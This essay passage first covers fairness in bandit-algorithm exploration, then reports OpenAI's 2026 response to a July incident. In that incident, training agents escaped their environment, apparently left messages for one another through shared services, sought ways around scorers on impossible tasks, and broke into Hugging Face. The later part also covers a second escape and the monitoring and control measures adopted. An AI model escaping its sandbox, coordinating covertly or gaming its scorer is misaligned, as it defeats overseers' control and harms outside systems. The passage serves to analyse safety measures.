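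Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two outcomes. With T drivers, any algorithm's loss must grow in proportion to √T on at least one version of the problem, while the better outcome's loss stays below a fixed limit.

The proof doesn't show that the harm is large. It sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√T on a reward scale from 0 to 1, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With a million drivers, the difference is 0.001, and about 2,500 drivers have a choice. Even if the system sent all 2,500 the wrong way, they would lose only about 2.5 units in total. More generally, a larger shared record doesn't necessarily help everyone who contributes to it.

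If drivers' circumstances vary enough, the system can avoid most of this problem by always choosing what looks best for the current driver. Raghavan and colleagues show that the harm to the minority then nearly disappears, under conditions similar to those in which this greedy approach learns well. A company should therefore check whether ordinary use already produces enough information before it asks anyone to accept an option that looks worse for them.

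An exploration budget doesn't ensure that losses are spread fairly among users. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the budget to cases where the best action differs from user to user, but the limit still applies to the total reward across users. If all users would normally get the same reward, a system could give 5 percent of them nothing and still deliver 95 percent of the baseline total, which is within a budget that allows a 10 percent loss.

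The company could apply the limit to each group separately. This protects small groups from large losses but slows learning about what works for them. With α = 0.1, a group's first trial that might yield no reward has to wait for the group's tenth member. If the group makes up 5 percent of users, that is about the 200th user overall. When the company can measure a trial's cost in money, it could also share the burden by paying the people who make the trial.

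### What OpenAI changed in 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI mainly changed where its agents could act and how closely it watched them. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Removing these services makes it harder for agents to leave messages for one another, but it doesn't change whether training rewards them for trying.

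OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. To test the new system, it replayed the July activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and new kinds of behavior may be harder to detect.

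On September 20, despite the new restrictions, a model in training reached the internet again, this time through a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources away from training, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview. OpenAI was also reviewing logs of agent activity going back to January. In November, OpenAI said that the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models without live internet access, and that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment.

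These measures require time and computing power from OpenAI, and they prevent agents from learning some things they could learn only from real use. The main evidence that the measures work also comes from the company's statements.

Better-designed tasks could give agents fewer reasons to explore in harmful ways. TechCentral.ie quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress as saying that roughly 200 impossible tasks essentially triggered the July incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a section titled "Difficult tasks without a safe exit." An agent that received credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible would have less reason to look for a way around the scorer. The developer would have to check these reports, or a model could learn to call every difficult task impossible.
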